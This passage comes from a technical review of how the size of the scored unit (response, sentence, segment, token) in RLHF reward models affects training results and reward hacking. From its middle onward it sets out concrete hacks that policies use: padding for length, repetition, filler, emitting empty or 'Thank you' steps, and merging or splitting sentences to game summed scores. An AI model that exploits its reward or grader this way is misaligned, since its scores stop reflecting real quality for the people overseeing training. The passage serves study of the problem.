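Moving from response-level to segment-level rewards raises the length-controlled AlpacaEval rate by 4.0 points. Replacing the position-adjusted normaliser with any of the other three lowers it by at least 10.7 points, which leaves the segment-level policy well behind the response-level one. If the sentence-level baseline used a conventional normaliser, that could explain its lower length-controlled rate. More generally, a unit size that does badly in one study may only have needed different reward scaling.

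Yin and colleagues also checked whether preference training had damaged other abilities, a side effect called the alignment tax. They found no such loss on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qiu and colleagues evaluated their policies only by win rate.

### Stability as the aim

Chen and colleagues keep an ordinary response-level reward model, so any improvement must come from the signal. But because their method also adjusts credit within sentences, it doesn't isolate the effect of sentence-level credit.

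They report that the method makes training more stable and robust across several datasets and optimisation settings. On agreement with preferences, they claim only that it remains competitive with existing methods of assigning credit. This claim is more modest than Qiu and colleagues', and it fits the theory that a response-level score is already correct on average. Dividing that score differently could make training more stable without improving the final policy.

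Stability still has practical value. Chen and colleagues mention occasional reward collapse as a problem with ordinary RLHF, and repeating failed runs costs developers money. A method that reaches the same quality more reliably could cost less overall. It could also win a comparison of single runs just because the baseline's run failed, which is another reason to train with several seeds.

### Cost and use by developers

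Sentence-level rewards require only modest extra computation. The reward model processes each response once, as a response-level model does, and its additional output layers are small. The main addition is the segmenter, which must process every response the policy generates.

The segmenter ablation allows a rough estimate of how much training time segmentation adds. If segmentation time is proportional to the number of layers, the nine-layer segmenter's six extra layers account for the 19.7% increase in training time, and the standard three layers take about 10%. Without them, a response-level run would be about a tenth shorter. At equal training time, the response-level policy would therefore get about two more batches on top of the roughly 21.

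Segment-level rewards could take less compute to set up, because PPO already runs the SFT model on every response to calculate the KL penalty, and the same pass can supply the segment boundaries. Chen and colleagues avoid training a new reward model, but their signal takes the most compute of the three, because the reward model also has to score every altered version of the response.

Best-of-N sampling shifts computation from training to inference. Choosing from 32 responses requires generating 32 for every prompt, whereas a trained policy generates one.

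No large developer is widely known to have reported training a released model with this kind of sentence-level reward model. Yin and colleagues include several Microsoft researchers, and some of the work took place during an internship there, but this is not evidence that Microsoft uses the method in its products.

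## How the size of the unit affects reward hacking

A response-level reward model gives each answer one score, however many sentences it contains. When a reward model scores smaller units, the policy can also change its total reward by writing more or fewer units. Whether this leads to padding, very short answers or neither depends on how training combines the scores.

### Incentives to write more or less

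The longer answer in the table below is worse on average, but a plain sum gives it the higher total. Subtracting a mean of 0.45 from every unit reverses the order.

| How training combines the scores | Five units at 0.5 | Ten units at 0.4 | An extra unit raises the total if it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.5 | 4.0 | above 0 |
| Sum after subtracting 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.5 | above 0.45 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | above the current average |
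| Softmax-weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.4 | above the current weighted sum |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.4 | never |

The softmax row assumes that a new unit doesn't change the relative weights of the others.

Rewards learned from averages contain an arbitrary constant. If these rewards are simply added up, that constant can determine whether the policy gets more reward by adding mediocre text or by stopping early.

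A reward model trained on summed rewards can use length to predict preferences. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. Giving every token a reward of 0.01 produces a gap of 1 between their totals, which predicts the preference with probability 0.73 whatever the answers contain. A policy trained on those rewards then gains 0.01 for each extra token. Qiu and colleagues say their token-level baseline sums token rewards, so it may have this problem.

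The learned weights in their own method sum to one, so the response score always lies between the lowest and highest sentence rewards, and padding can't raise it without limit. But during policy training, each new sentence receives its own weighted reward, which can be positive even when the sentence lowers the response score. This incentive to add sentences weakens as the answer grows. If all sentences have equal weights and each new one has a reward of 0.3, the tenth receives 0.03 and the thirtieth 0.01. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, a sentence whose log ratios add up to 2 incurs a penalty of 0.02, so the reward for adding a sentence no longer exceeds the penalty after about fifteen sentences.

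### Answer length

The table shows average answer lengths on AlpacaEval, in characters. The first two policies are from Qiu and colleagues, and the other three are from Yin and colleagues.

| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | Tulu 3 8B | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 1,473 | 1,271 | 1,221 |
| Response-level | 467 | 1,587 | 2,164 | 1,542 | 2,218 |
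| Sentence-level | 558 | 1,447 | 2,626 | | |
| Segment-level | | | 2,257 | 1,795 | 2,264 |
| Token-level | 2,190 | 2,105 | 1,940 | 1,687 | 1,744 |

Qiu and colleagues don't say what unit they measure length in, but it must be characters, because the averages are above 2,000 and their limit was 512 tokens. The same limit applied during policy training, so the token-level policies would probably have written more without it than these figures show.

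Qiu and colleagues call the long answers "length hacking". The 3B results support this, because the token-level policy wrote 4.7 times as much as the response-level one without a higher win rate. At 8B it wrote a third more and had slightly higher win rates, so some of the extra text may have been useful. Qiu and colleagues don't report how the token-level reward model's scores changed with length, so it is only a reasonable inference that the policy lengthened its answers because the reward model favoured length.

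They also claim that the sentence-level model is more robust to length bias. Their results support this when it is compared with the token-level baseline, but are mixed when it is compared with the response-level model. The sentence-level policy's answers were 19% longer than the response-level policy's at 3B and 9% shorter at 8B. Much of the 3B difference seems to come from the reward model itself rather than from rewarding each sentence. When the same sentence-level model gave one score per response, the answers averaged 623 characters, compared with 558 when it rewarded each sentence.

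In Yin and colleagues' experiments the order is almost reversed. With Phi-3-mini, the sentence-level policy wrote the longest answers and the token-level policy the shortest of the four trained policies. The two papers use different sentence-level methods. Yin and colleagues split text at commas and colons as well as full stops, and their policy training adds up the unit scores, so the policy has many small opportunities to collect reward. Their token-level baseline may also differ, since they use averages to train their segment-level reward model and may have done the same for tokens. With averages, the reward model could not predict preferences for longer answers by giving every token the same reward.

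The placement of rewards affected length at least as much as the size of the unit did. Yin and colleagues tried three ways of giving a segment's reward to its tokens:

| Placement of a segment's reward | Average length |
|---|---|
| All of it on the last token | 2,666 |
| An equal share on each token | 2,257 |
| The full reward on every token | 1,795 |

This range of 871 characters is wider than the range of 686 across the four unit sizes for the same policy. Yin and colleagues found that long texts in training typically contained some very negative segments. They suggest that repeating a negative reward on every token in a segment penalises long answers too strongly, while placing it on one token among many zeros weakens its effect. For example, repeating a reward of −2 across a ten-token segment gives a total of −20.

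The first two placements give the same total reward, so they reward the same answers if later rewards are not discounted. But the resulting answers differed in length by about 400 characters, so length can't be predicted from the incentives alone. It also depends on how easily the policy learns from the rewards.

Sentence boundaries may matter too. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of segmenters, answers from the policy trained with the one-layer segmenter averaged 314 characters, compared with 554 for the nine-layer segmenter and 623 for the three-layer one. That policy had the lowest raw win rate of the three, but the highest after correction for length (65.86%). The one-layer segmenter may have been the worst, as they suggest, or it may have led to shorter answers that the judge undervalued.

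A reward model used on units it wasn't trained to score can also make answers too short. When Yin and colleagues used a response-level model to reward segments, Phi-3-mini's answers shrank to an average of 691 characters, less than half their length before training. Unfinished answers may have scored below zero, so that each additional segment lowered the total reward.

### Repetition and filler

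Yin and colleagues compared two reward models on an answer about earthquakes that their policy produced during training. The answer repeats a sentence about tectonic plates and accumulated stress several times. Their segment-level model gave the repeated sentences consistently low rewards, while the token-level model still gave high rewards to some of their tokens.

One reason could be that a repetition is hard to recognise from its first few tokens. "The movement of" could begin a new point or a repetition, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. This can't fully explain the example, because the token-level model still rewarded the tokens the second time the sentence was repeated, when the pattern should have been clear.

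The example is also a poor guide to how the trained policies behaved. With Phi-3-mini, the token-level policy wrote shorter answers than the other three, so the high rewards for repeated tokens evidently did not lead it to write very long answers. Counting repeated sentences in each policy's answers would be a better test than colour-coding the rewards in one answer.

Qiu and colleagues' sample answers suggest that some filler survives training with a sentence-level reward model, even though irrelevant remarks usually occupy whole sentences and so should be easy to penalise. When asked about weird Christmas traditions, the sentence-level policy ends by recommending love and unity and suggesting that the reader discuss traditions with a friend. Qiu and colleagues praise this as an engaging conclusion, but it doesn't help answer the question. The response-level policy also ends with a remark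 about warmth and goodwill, so the habit may come from the SFT model or from preferences that all the reward models learned.

### Step rewards in mathematics

Evidence of hacking is clearer with process reward models, because a checker can compare the final answer with the correct one. A policy whose step rewards rise while its accuracy falls is exploiting the reward model.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions, then used its scores to train policies on about 8,000 problems. One example from training is a wrong solution with nine steps, of which the first three plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The table shows each step's reward and the return its tokens would receive, ignoring baselines and the KL penalty. The step rewards are recovered from the returns published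 in the paper, and the last column applies the paper's formula for an exact minimum.

| Step | Reward | Return with a sum | Return with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
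| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, the wrong solution has a total reward of 2.54. Training makes the planning steps more probable and every solution step less probable, including the fourth, which the reward model scored highly. The policy can therefore learn to plan without solving anything, and Cheng and colleagues observed this.

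They propose making the lowest step reward the value of the whole solution. Every step up to the worst one receives that value, and later steps receive nothing. To do this without changing the rest of the training code, they replace each reward r_i with

r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T).

As T approaches zero, only the lowest reward remains. They set T to 0.1. Like Qiu and colleagues' response score, this is a softmax-weighted sum, but here the lowest reward always gets the largest weight. Qiu and colleagues' weights come from preference data, so they might not emphasise the worst sentence.

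The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for policies trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Summed step rewards, at training step 80 | about 30% |
| Minimum step reward | 49.3% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step reward, with known answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and runs with process rewards reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps needed with final answers alone.

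The reported average for the minimum is 49.3%, but the five scores listed average 48.3%, so one of the numbers is probably wrong and the minimum's small lead over training on final answers may not exist. Almost all of the further gain from adding known answers comes from one small test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Cheng and colleagues also report results from each run's best checkpoint, which leaves out any later decline.

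These problems can't explain such a large difference between the sum and the minimum, but its cause is less certain. The minimum keeps returns within the range of a single step reward, while a sum can grow with the number of steps. An average would also limit returns, so testing one would help show whether the minimum works better because it focuses on the worst step or because it keeps returns smaller.

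The minimum delayed hacking but did not prevent it. At step 270, the policy's step rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to produce irrelevant text such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it can give such a step a high score without information about whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues found this hack in every run that relied only on the process reward model. Checking some of the problems against known answers reduced it, but most open-ended requests have no known answer.

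Repetition caused another collapse, in a run that combined doubled process rewards with known answers. At training step 361, some long, highly repetitive solutions reached the right answer and earned the reward for correctness, and training collapsed four steps later. Cheng and colleagues tried treating such solutions as incorrect, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition measure didn't detect. Their process reward model did not penalise the repetition even though it scored whole steps, which makes this a counterexample to the earthquake answer. Its training data probably contained nothing like the repetitive solutions.

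Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found an even wider gap between reward and accuracy. When they trained policies on competition mathematics problems with two process reward models, the rewards became nearly perfect while accuracy stayed below about 4%. One of the reward models scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so taking the minimum did not prevent the problem. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were very difficult, so accuracy could not realistically have improved much. Even so, such high rewards for solutions that were almost all wrong show that the reward models had stopped measuring correctness.

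These experiments don't show that smaller units are easier to hack. Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of combining step rewards, and compare both with checked final answers. Neither they nor Tiwari and colleagues compare a process reward model with a response-level reward model trained on similar data, which would test the effect of unit size.

### Whether a rising score means better answers

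Qiu and colleagues' training curve rose faster with sentence rewards than with one score per response, but the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the scores on the curve. Real improvement and successful reward hacking would both make the curve rise, so readers can't tell them apart from the curve alone.

Faster optimisation could even make hacking start sooner. If sentence rewards help the policy exploit real differences in quality more efficiently, they may also help it exploit the reward model's mistakes. The final win rates suggest that the policy improved, but they come from one point in a fairly short run of about 21,000 responses, at one response per prompt. When Cheng and colleagues used the minimum, hacking appeared at step 270, after about 138,000 responses. The tasks are too different to predict when a sentence-level policy would begin to hack, but a good result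 after 21,000 responses is weak evidence of what would happen after many more.

Gao and colleagues designed a test for reward hacking in 2022. A large "gold" reward model labels the preference pairs used to train a smaller proxy. As training on the proxy's scores moves the policy away from its starting point, the gold model also scores the policy's answers. Hacking appears when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

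For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d), where d = √KL.

The coefficient α sets how much the policy gains early on, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold score has risen by βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL of about 20 and the gain is 1.8. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL of about 41 and raises the gain to 2.2. A modest change in a reward model's errors can therefore make a large difference to how far a policy can safely move.

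To test unit size, researchers could train response-level, sentence-level and token-level proxies on the same gold labels, optimise a policy against each, and plot the gold score against KL divergence from the initial policy. Sentence-level scoring would reduce hacking if the gold score peaked higher or at a higher KL. Comparing policies after equal training time would be less informative, because one might have moved further from the initial policy. Each curve would need several runs, and a record of answer length to show whether padding explains a decline in gold score.

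Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and the amount of data, but not the size of the scored unit. They also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance. Qiu and colleagues use a KL penalty, which they say mitigates reward hacking. It may do this by keeping the policy close to the SFT model, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't reduce reward hacking at a given distance from that model.

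Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They scored whole responses and studied how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory gives an upper bound of

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With the 64,000 pairs that Qiu and colleagues used and p = 0.01, the limit from the data is 3.8σ. Increasing K beyond about 7 can't raise this limit, and doubling the data raises it only to 4.0σ.

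The bound applies however researchers fit the reward model. In theory, splitting responses into sentences can't raise it, because this adds no comparisons. But the theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so learning about one response provides no information about another. Real responses share sentences and ideas, and if a sentence-level model learns more from those shared parts, it could benefit from information the theory leaves out. This is one reason to run the experiment across unit sizes instead of relying on the formula.

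Qiu and colleagues' best-of-N results come closest to such a test, because an independent judge evaluates the answers as selection becomes stronger. The sentence-level model kept its lead up to N = 32, but the KL from best-of-N sampling is about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 2.5 at that point. A reward model that performs well in this range could still fail under the stronger optimisation of a longer training run.

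Controlling length doesn't rule out hacking either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. Adding a length correction to training changed the balance between KL and win rate, but the win rate still eventually fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. This would fit the results for the token-level policies, which had much more excess length at 3B than at 8B, although Qiu and colleagues used an 8B reward model for both.

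The reward model's errors also grow during training if its parameters stay fixed. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) list length, Markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit. They update a small part of a response-level reward model as the policy changes, and report gains of 2.9 to 6.1 points in length-controlled win rate. A sentence-level model might benefit from similar updates, since training can change both what the policy writes and how it divides its text into sentences.

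### Problems that sentence scores may miss

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking partly to compression. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so good and bad behaviour can receive the same score. Sentence rewards preserve more detail because they score each sentence separately, but they may still miss faults that don't belong to any one sentence. The examples below are inferences from how the methods work, except where they refer to a reported result.

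Labels on individual sentences can miss omissions, such as a cleaning guide's failure to warn against mixing bleach with ammonia. A differential reward can take the omission into account, because the last prefix score covers the complete answer. But this works only if the reward model's input shows that the answer has ended. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the same END token follows every sentence, including the last. Unless something else marks the end of the answer, the model can't distinguish a missing warning from one still to come. Cheng and colleagues' process reward model showed this weakness when it gave high rewards to empty solutions.

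Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring sentence can make omissions worse. Adding a sentence never raises the minimum, so a policy has no direct incentive to include a useful warning if a simpler sentence already scores well. In mathematics, this problem is limited when training also checks the final answer, because the policy still has to reach one. In ordinary writing, the policy could improve its score by removing everything except its highest-scoring sentence.

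Contradictions can also go unpenalised when a checker labels each sentence separately. Suppose a policy considers 91 equally likely to be prime or not prime. If a true sentence earns 1 and a false one −1, guessing has an expected reward of 0. Stating both possibilities in separate sentences earns exactly 0, so the policy loses nothing by contradicting itself. Using the lowest sentence score as the reward would discourage this, because the contradictory response would always score −1. A reward model that takes earlier sentences into account could also penalise the second statement for conflicting with the first, but only if it had learned to recognise such conflicts from its training data.

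If training adds up separate sentence scores, the policy can also raise its reward by splitting sentences. "Keep it in a closed bag at room temperature" might score 0.5, while "Keep it in a closed bag" and "Keep it at room temperature" might score 0.4 each, for a total of 0.8. Using unweighted differences between successive prefix scores avoids this incentive, because the intermediate scores cancel and only the final score matters.

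Averaging sentence scores or taking their minimum can instead reward merging sentences. In an answer about stale bread, "My cousin owns a bakery" might score −0.3 on its own. The policy could avoid the negative score by merging it into a better sentence, such as "Keep it in a closed bag, as my cousin does at her bakery", without making the remark any more useful.

Cheng and colleagues observed an extreme form of merging, in which the policy eventually put everything into one enormous step. This happened in a version of their method that subtracted a baseline, the average reward per step, from every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. If two solutions both have a total reward of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1, a solution with two steps ends up with 0.4, while one with eight ends up with −0.2. They fixed this by subtracting the baseline per token instead of per step.

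Qiu and colleagues' segmenter provides some protection because it splits very long sentences at punctuation such as commas and semicolons, but a policy could still merge two short sentences without reaching the length limit. Yin and colleagues instead set boundaries by how predictable the text is to the SFT model. Repeated text is usually easy to predict, so it should form fewer segments and offer fewer chances to add to a summed reward. But a policy could also change the number of segments by making its wording more or less predictable without changing the meaning.
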